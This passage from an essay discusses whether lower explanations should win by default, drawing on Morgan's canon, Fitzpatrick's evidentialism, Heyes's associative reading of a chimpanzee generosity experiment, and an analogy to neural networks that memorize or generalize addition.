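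Real networks can also contain both solutions, which makes the choice between them partly artificial. The networks that Doshi and colleagues trained could add and had also memorized false answers, and some semi-grokked networks may remain mixtures. It is better to explain such a network's answers case by case. When it gives a false training answer, the memorizing part must be responsible. When it gets a held-out pair right, the waves probably produced the answer. For a training pair with a true answer, both parts can raise the same logit, so both may have contributed.

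Treating the canon as a choice between two complete explanations is a problem in psychology as well as in machine learning. Heyes reviews evidence that associative learning contributes to complex human decisions, including judgments about causes, even though people can also reason. But the measures still conflict when both processes contribute. If the evidence left it open whether a network mostly memorizes or mostly adds, we would still need a scale to say which explanation is lower.

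### Evidence instead of a default

Researchers can tell which solution a network has by testing it on held-out pairs and inspecting it, so arguably they don't need to rank the solutions. Fitzpatrick reached a similar conclusion about animals in 2008, when he proposed replacing the canon with a principle he calls evidentialism, under which researchers should not endorse one explanation over another unless the evidence favors it. The principle applies equally to higher and lower explanations, so it doesn't need a scale.

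Fitzpatrick's case against the strong version of the canon begins with evidence that fits two explanations equally well. Under the canon, researchers must accept the lower one, even though the evidence doesn't favor it. He discusses the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued that simpler processes could explain experiments on whether animals monitor their own mental states, and provisionally concluded that animals lack this ability. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism" because the conclusion rests on the possibility of another explanation, when researchers could just as easily leave the question open.

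A default can also slow research. Karl von Frisch spent decades investigating whether honeybees tell each other where to find food, although there was a simpler explanation, that they follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have discovered the bees' dance language if he had accepted the simpler explanation at the start. Researchers also tend not to examine an explanation closely if it wins by default. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has long argued that traditional models of associative learning fail to explain even standard conditioning experiments.

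The weaker version of the canon avoids some of these problems because it lets researchers suspend judgment. Its defenders say it makes researchers investigate further. Fitzpatrick replies that researchers can also accept a lower explanation too quickly, as behaviorists did when they took conditioning to explain all animal behavior. The canon guards only against accepting a higher explanation too quickly, though both mistakes call for more evidence.

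Heyes agrees that associative explanations should not win by default, but argues that researchers too often ignore them. Her main example is an experiment by Horner and colleagues with six female chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee chose between two colors of token. One color earned a piece of banana for her alone, and the other also earned a piece for a partner in the next enclosure. The chimpanzees chose the second color more often when a partner was present, and the researchers interpreted this as sensitivity to the needs of others.

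Heyes points out that the banana came wrapped in paper, which rustled loudly when a chimpanzee opened it. Each chimpanzee heard this sound just before she ate, so she may have come to like it, as Pavlov's dogs came to respond to a bell. Choosing the second color produced the sound twice. When no partner was present, neither color led to a second rustle, and the chimpanzees chose at random. The associative explanation fits both results without assuming that the chimpanzees cared about their partners.

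Heyes thinks this makes association a plausible explanation, and the next step is to find a prediction on which the explanations differ. If the chimpanzees cared about others, they might have been more generous to relatives, close companions or those who had recently helped them. If they liked the rustling, their choice of partner shouldn't have mattered. Horner and colleagues looked for such differences and found none, which supports the associative explanation, but Heyes warns that the test may have been too insensitive to detect them.

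Held-out pairs distinguish memorizing from generalizing in a network much more decisively than experiments distinguish between explanations of animal behavior, because a researcher can test thousands of pairs in a moment. Mercado objects that the results of even careful animal experiments usually fit several explanations, so relying on evidence alone may lead to "deadlocked juries".

Mercado doesn't think this justifies the canon, which in his view leads to unjustified verdicts about animals' minds. But it means evidentialism will often leave researchers without an answer. They may still have to choose which explanation to test first, or how to treat an animal in the meantime. For those decisions, they can compare how bad a mistake in each direction would be, and that doesn't depend on which explanation is lower.
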